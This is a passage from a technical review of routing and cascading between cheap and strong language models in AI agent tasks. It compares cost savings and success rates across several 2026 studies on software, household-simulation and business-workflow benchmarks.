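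Bouchard also simulated confidence scores to find out why longer cascades helped so little. Adding a third model improved accuracy on four of the five benchmarks when the scores were very good and reflected only whether the current model was right. The benefit disappeared when equally good scores also reflected how hard the question was for every model, because the cascade then escalated many questions that the later models couldn't answer either.

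Running an expensive model at low effort is another option, as the comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Opus 5.5 on CoworkerBench showed. A cascade from Opus 5.5 at low effort to Opus 5.5 at maximum effort would cost about $2.36 per task with a perfect verifier, over five times as much as Astra at low effort. The cascade would match Astra's pass rate only if Opus 5.5 succeeded at low effort but failed at maximum effort on at least eight of every hundred tasks.

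The best single configuration also changes as new models appear. An operator who switched from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched Astra's overall benchmark score, might save 85%. In the running example, the cascade saves 60% with a perfect verifier.

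## How routers and cascades have performed with agents

Early routers and cascades for language models handled single questions. FrugalGPT, a cascade from 2023, sends each question to the cheapest model first. A small scoring model then estimates whether the answer is right, and if the score is too low, the question goes to the next model. RouteLLM, a 2024 router trained on people's preferences between models' answers, chooses a strong or a weak model before either one answers.

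Neither routers nor cascades transfer reliably to new models and questions. In *Brick*, Massa and Cristofanilli (2026) tested a public version of each on 5,504 questions with a choice of three models. RouteLLM, the router, sent practically every question to the most expensive model, so it saved nothing. FrugalGPT, the cascade, answered 69.4% of the questions correctly at 0.41 cents per question, while the mid-priced model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, got 73.7% right by itself at 0.29 cents. Massa and Cristofanilli's own router, Brick, reached 77.0% at 2.2 cents, compared with 75.0% at 3.1 cents for the most expensive model. But they had calibrated Brick on results from the same dataset, an advantage the older methods didn't have.

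### What changes with agents

An agent's task consists of many calls to a model, so an operator can choose a model once per task, choose again at every call, or change models once partway through. The calls share a context, so a cheap model's subtle mistake on an early turn stays in the input to every later call. Changing models also loses the cache, which in the earlier example raised the input cost of turn fifty from $0.06 to $1.08.

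Agents also change things outside the conversation. An operator can discard a bad answer to a question, but an agent may have edited files or sent a message. Before a second model can start over, the operator has to restore the original state, which is easy if the agent was working on a copy of a software project but impossible if it has sent an email.

Evidence of failure often comes late, too. Lei and Huang (2026), in *TACIT-SWITCH*, looked for warning signs in 274 runs by a small model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulator of household tasks. In 237 of the runs, the model repeated an action three times in a row, but on average the first such repetition came only around the eighth action. Software tests provide evidence even later, because they can check a fix only after the agent has written it.

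### A cascade with a time limit

Zhou and colleagues, whose comparison of GLM-4.7-Flash with the larger GLM-4.7 appeared in the last section, tested the simplest kind of cascade. They ran each model separately on SWE-bench Verified, with a two-hour limit per run, then used the records to simulate a cascade on the 466 tasks with complete records for both models.

Every task starts on the small model. If the small model runs out of time, returns an empty or broken fix, or fails the benchmark's tests, the large model starts over from the original code, with none of the small model's edits or notes. The GPU-hours of both attempts count toward the task's total. The table shows the results with the small model's best time limit, 120 minutes.

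| Tasks | Large model alone (GPU-hours) | Cascade (GPU-hours) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (under 15 minutes for a person) | 821 | 546 | 33.5% |
| Medium and hard | 1,764 | 1,614 | 8.5% |
| All | 2,585 | 2,160 | 16.4% |

The overall saving is modest because the small model fails on more than half of the tasks and still uses a fair amount of compute. The large model averaged about 5.5 GPU-hours and 41.6 minutes per task, which implies it occupied eight GPUs. If the small model occupied one, the reported times imply it spent almost an hour per task, using about 17% of the large model's GPU-hours. With 56% of tasks escalated, the simple cascade formula would then predict a saving of 27%. The actual saving was lower because the escalated tasks took the large model longer than average.

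Zhou and colleagues argue that the time limit works as a signal of difficulty, because tasks the small model can solve tend to finish early. Their results support this less than they appear to, because the best limit was the same two hours that applied to every run, so it never stopped a run that would otherwise have continued. Shorter limits saved less because they interrupted runs that would have succeeded. The best version of the cascade relied mainly on the benchmark's tests to detect failure.

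Someone with a new bug has to rely on weaker tests. The small model alone would solve about 44% of these tasks, and the cascade solved 73.4%. For the cascade to match the large model's 71.2%, a programmer's own tests would have to catch about 93% of the failures that the large model could repair. A project's existing tests may catch far fewer, since they missed the bug.

The simulated router saved 17.9%, only slightly more than the cascade. It used human estimates of difficulty to send hard tasks straight to the large model and treated easy and medium tasks as the cascade did, so it handled only 38 of the 466 tasks differently. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a simple cascade captures most of the benefit of routing, but a router that perfectly predicted which tasks the small model would fail could skip all of those attempts and save about 26% on the one-GPU estimate.

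The cascade saves 0.9 GPU-hours per task but adds 43 minutes, or about 47 minutes of waiting for each GPU-hour saved. Limiting the small model to 30 minutes reduces the added delay to 24 minutes but saves fewer GPU-hours. The saving could differ on a busy cluster, because up to 30 tasks shared the hardware, while the calculation treated each task as if it had the GPUs to itself.

### Handing over from a cheap model to a strong one

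Restarting a task from scratch with the strong model discards any progress the cheap model has made. Lei and Huang instead let the strong model continue from the current state, and trained a rule for deciding when to hand over. They ran both models once on every training task. When only the strong model succeeded, a third model read the cheap model's failed run and marked the range of steps where a handover looked useful and recovery still looked possible.

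During a new run, the rule keeps a running total, R, of warning signs such as uncertainty, invalid actions and lack of progress. It hands over permanently when

π × F(R) ≥ α,

where π is the estimated chance that the strong model could do the task from the start, F(R) is the estimated chance that the warning signs have passed the level at which a handover is useful, and α is a threshold that depends on the budget. Computing this takes no extra model calls. In one run, the cheap model had to put a clean ladle on a dining table. It picked up the ladle and then repeatedly put it down and picked it up again without washing it. The strong model took over after nine actions and finished the task in six.

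The next table shows results on 274 ALFWorld tasks with models of 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Compute is the number of model calls, weighted by model size. The last column shows how many tasks a random mix of the two models would solve with the same compute.

| Policy | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Random mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model only | 48 | 99 | 48 |
| Check after 4 actions, then continue or restart | 115 | 190 | 144 |
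| Router that decides before the start | 127 | 192 | 146 |
| Handover after 16 actions | 137 | 181 | 134 |
| Handover by the trained rule | 159 | 183 | 136 |
| Strong model only | 163 | 208 | 163 |

The trained rule solved 22 more tasks than a handover at a fixed point, at nearly the same cost (95% interval for the gain, 3.3 to 12.8 percentage points). It beat the random mix by about as much. The fixed handover roughly matched the mix, and the two policies that decide earlier did worse. The trained rule cost 12% less than using the strong model for everything and solved four fewer tasks.

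The advantage is less certain than these figures suggest, because the original runs lacked the uncertainty signal on 174 tasks. In a rerun with complete data, the trained rule solved 153 tasks at a cost of 193, and the fixed handover solved 141 at a cost of 179. Using the fixed handover on some tasks and the strong model alone on the rest would have solved about 151 for the same cost as the trained rule. The exact timing of the handover also mattered little. In a separate test on 34 tasks, the strong model solved 21 when it took over at the recommended step, 23 when it took over three steps earlier, and 18 when it took over three steps later.

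On 67 data-analysis tasks, the rule solved 49 at about half the cost of the strong model, which solved 46. The rule's three-task lead over the strong model and its four-task lead over other routing methods could both be due to chance.

### Which direction to switch

Handing over from a cheap model to a strong one works much less well on software. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Handoff Tax* on SWE-bench Verified, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched models at seven points in the run, in both directions, for 58,000 runs including variations. They also tested web research and tasks whose instructions arrive in stages.

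Two figures describe each method of handing work from the cheap model to the strong one: how much of the gap in success rate between the models it closes, and how much of the cheap model's cost advantage it keeps. A random mix that uses the strong model for 30% of tasks closes 30% of the gap and keeps 70% of the advantage. The two figures for any random mix add up to 100%, so a method is worthwhile only if its total exceeds 100%.

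| Tasks and models | Direction | Gap closed | Cost advantage kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, Claude | Cheap to strong | 47% | −285% | −238% |
| Software, GPT | Cheap to strong | 36% | 26% | 62% |
| Software, Claude | Strong to cheap | 50% | 80% | 130% |
| Software, GPT | Strong to cheap | 79% | 14% | 93% |
| Web research, GPT | Cheap to strong | 96% | −30% | 66% |
| Web research, GPT | Strong to cheap | 57% | 77% | 134% |
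| Staged instructions, Claude | Cheap to strong | 86% | 36% | 122% |
| Staged instructions, Claude | Strong to cheap | 31% | 53% | 84% |

Switching from Haiku to Opus partway through a task gave the worst result. It cost $1.61 per task and succeeded 69.2% of the time, while Opus alone cost $0.72 and succeeded 79.2% of the time. Discarding Haiku's unfinished work and starting again with Opus was cheaper than switching, at $0.90 including the cost of Haiku's work. Haiku takes many more steps than Opus, and after the switch Opus had to read all of them on every turn. Each Opus step cost 2.2 times as much as when Opus received only a summary.

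Inheriting the cheap model's history also lowered the strong model's success rate. When Ganz and colleagues deleted that history but kept the cheap model's edits to the files, success rose from 69.2% to 72.4% with Claude and from 67.5% to 79.7% with GPT, perhaps because the strong model otherwise follows the cheap one's mistakes. When the strong model handed over to the cheap one, deleting the history lowered success, apparently because the cheap model benefits from the strong one's reasoning. In ALFWorld the strong model received at most 4,000 characters of history, which may partly explain why escalation worked better there.

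The pattern reverses when instructions arrive in stages, because the full task becomes clear only at the end. The model that takes over is the first one able to solve the task, so it helps if the strong model takes over.

*AgentBaton* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts a task with a strong model and switches to a cheaper one partway through. A small detector examines the run after each turn and hands over to the cheaper model once the strong model has produced a substantial piece of work, received feedback from running it, and narrowed what remains to local repairs and checks. Across 11 pairs of models and two benchmarks, this cut costs by 65.9% on average. The success rate changed by less than 5% in relative terms in 12 of the 22 comparisons and fell by at least 5% in the other ten.

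Qwen 3.8 27B was the cheap model in just over half of the comparisons, and Li and colleagues counted it as free because it can run on an operator's own machine. Even so, on DeepSWE's long software tasks, two of the combinations with Qwen cost more than GPT-5.6 Luna alone and solved no more tasks. Luna solved 60.2% of the tasks at $0.40 per task. GPT-5.6 Sol followed by Qwen solved the same share at $1.02, and GLM-5.3 followed by Qwen solved 58.4% at $0.49.

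Handing over to Luna, a paid model, gave better results. Claude Opus 5 alone solved 67.3% of the DeepSWE tasks at $9.91 per task. Opus followed by Luna solved 76.1% at $2.92 per task, which is ten more of the 113 tasks at less than a third of the cost. Compared with Luna alone, the combination costs about $16 for each additional task solved. Some of the gain in success rate may be due to chance, but the saving is much too large to be explained that way.

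### Choosing a model at every step

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *AgentRouter*, go further and choose a model for each step of a workflow. Their router is a small classifier that picks one of four models, from GPT-4o down to Llama-3-8B, based on features such as the type of step, the depth of reasoning it seems to need and the required output format. To train it, they ran every step of 6,250 workflows on all four models and labelled each step with the cheapest model whose work was nearly as good as GPT-4o's. When labelling a step, they assumed that the earlier steps had also used the cheapest adequate model, so the labels account for the imperfect context that cheaper models produce.

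On 2,400 new workflows, the router cut costs by 71.8% and kept 97.3% of the quality of using GPT-4o for every step. FrugalGPT, applied to each step, saved 44.1% and kept 96.8% of the quality, and RouteLLM saved 31.4% and kept 94.2%. Only 14% of the steps needed GPT-4o.

These workflows had 4 to 12 steps, with the sequence known or predictable in advance, so the method doesn't cover a coding agent that decides what to do next after reading each result. The system also reran failed steps with GPT-4o when a workflow's quality was too low, and in the experiment it used the correct answers to measure that quality. Fewer than 4% of workflows had reruns, but the total loss of quality was only 2.7%, so the reruns may have meaningfully reduced that loss.

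Switching freely between models did much worse with real coding agents. Li and colleagues tested MTRouter on DeepSWE, letting it choose between GLM-5.3 and Qwen on every turn. It solved 58.4% of tasks for $3.67 each, while GLM-5.3 alone solved 61.1% for $3.16.

A cascade can also run at every step, but Massa and Cristofanilli object to the cost. The cascade keeps no record of the cheap model's failure on one call, so on the next it tries that model again, pays for another rejected answer and adds another delay. In their question-answering test, rejected answers raised FrugalGPT's cost per question by 47%, and an agent would incur that kind of overhead on every call.

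Even with its overhead, the FrugalGPT cascade has a lower estimated cost than Brick at its highest quality setting. Massa and Cristofanilli multiplied their costs for single questions by the number of steps, without running an agent. For 20 steps, this gives $0.08 for FrugalGPT and $0.44 for Brick. In this estimate, the overhead is the same share of the total cost however many steps there are. FrugalGPT was less accurate, answering 69.4% of questions correctly, compared with 77.0% for Brick.

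An operator can also avoid the repeated overhead by deciding once per task, as the timeout cascade does. Son and colleagues' router also decides once, after the cheap model's first three turns. In their test with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, it scored 0.780 on a scale where 1 would mean matching the strong model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. A version that saw only the task description scored about 0.627. A similar check after four actions did poorly in Lei and Huang's ALFWorld test, perhaps because warning signs there usually appeared later.

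Another approach is to choose a model for every step while planning the task. In *Planner-as-Router*, Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026) had a planning model do this for 54 business tasks, such as combining records from two databases. Compared with using the most expensive model throughout, the method cut costs by 44% and lowered accuracy from 29.0% to 26.1%. The cheapest model alone scored 24.6% for about a fifth of the full cost. Choosing randomly between the cheapest and most expensive models would have scored about 26.5% for the same cost as the planner's choices, so the results don't show that the planner chose well. All these accuracy differences are within the margin of error.

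### Why the savings differ so much

| Scheme | Saving | Success compared with the strongest model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap-to-strong handover, household tasks | 12% of weighted calls | 58.0% against 59.5% |
| Timeout cascade, software | 16.4% of GPU-hours | 73.4% against 71.2% |
| Models assigned by a planner, business tasks | 44% of dollars | 26.1% against 29.0% |
| Strong-to-cheap handover, software and command-line work | 65.9% of dollars | Mixed results across 22 comparisons |
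| Model chosen at each step, fixed workflows | 71.8% of dollars | 97.3% of the quality |

The price gap between the models limits how much a router or cascade can save. In Paul and Nandy's test, GPT-4o's output tokens cost 83 times as much as the smallest model's. In ALFWorld, a call to the strong model cost only three times as much as a call to the cheap one. The cheap model also needed about 44 calls per task, compared with 31 for the strong one, so a full run with the cheap model cost almost half as much as one with the strong model. Even if the cheap model had solved every task, it would have saved only 52%.

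Savings also depend on the mix of tasks. The timeout cascade saved four times as much on easy tasks as on the rest. Paul and Nandy's router saved 76% on document analysis and 64% on code, where more of the steps needed GPT-4o.

Savings also look larger when the original model is inefficient. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and an operator who already uses a newer, cheaper model would save less than 72%. On Terminal-Bench, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Luna for every task would save 93% and lower the success rate from 87.6% to 82.2%. A router or cascade needs to beat this kind of simple replacement as well as the strong model alone.

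Routers do best on work that resembles their training data. Paul and Nandy trained a router on workflows from two software frameworks. On workflows from a third framework, the router's accuracy fell by 6–9% and the saving dropped to 58%.

### How well difficulty can be predicted

Most of these schemes depend on predicting which tasks or steps will be hard. Human estimates of difficulty are somewhat useful for this, since the small model in the timeout cascade did much better on tasks that experts thought were quick than on those they thought were long. But over half of the tasks fell in between, and the small model solved just over a third of these, so the estimates are little help in choosing a model for them.

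Expert estimates of a task's difficulty only weakly predict how many tokens it will use. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between difficulty ratings and token use on SWE-bench Verified. Roughly speaking, when experts rated one task as harder than another, the harder task used more tokens about two thirds of the time. About 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour.

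Agents predict their own token use poorly. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and then estimate how many tokens it would need to fix the bug. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, so the best predictions explained about 15% of the variation. Every model tended to underestimate its use, especially of input tokens.

The forecasts also cost money. Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts cost about a third as much as the task, and those of two older Claude models cost more than twice as much as the task. GPT-5.2's cost less than 6% as much and correlated moderately with actual token use. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But routing depends most on whether one path is more likely to succeed, and even a perfect forecast of token use would not show that, since an impossible task may use many tokens on either path.

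Training a router on past results doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 task descriptions to predict whether Qwen would succeed. It was right on 99.55% of the training examples, but on the test benchmarks it sent only one task to Qwen. It had probably memorised the examples instead of learning what makes a task easy.

Prompting the strong model to hand over on its own worked no better. Li and colleagues instructed three models to hand over once the remaining work had become simple. On 113 tasks, Kimi K3 never handed over and GLM-5.3 did so six times. GPT-5.6 Sol handed over every time, but its average cost fell only from $5.32 to $3.75. The separate detector cut it to $1.02, with a slightly lower success rate.

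### Switching models in everyday use

Codex, Claude Code and Amazon's Kiro all let users change models in the middle of a run, as Ganz and colleagues note, so the user can act as the router. The natural approach, starting with a cheap model and switching to a stronger one when the agent gets stuck, did worst in the software tests. Users with a stuck agent would often do better to start over with the strong model, or at least to clear the conversation and keep the edited files. Switching to a cheaper model once the difficult part is done is more promising, particularly if the cheaper model can read the earlier history.

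Paul and Nandy report that 55–70% of the steps in business systems they have operated didn't need a frontier model. Those systems handled document processing, compliance reviews and customer contacts. The figure comes from observation in practice rather than a controlled test. It is close to the 64% of steps that the two cheapest models could handle in their experiment, but the experiment covered similar structured work, so it is a poor guide to what a coding agent could save.
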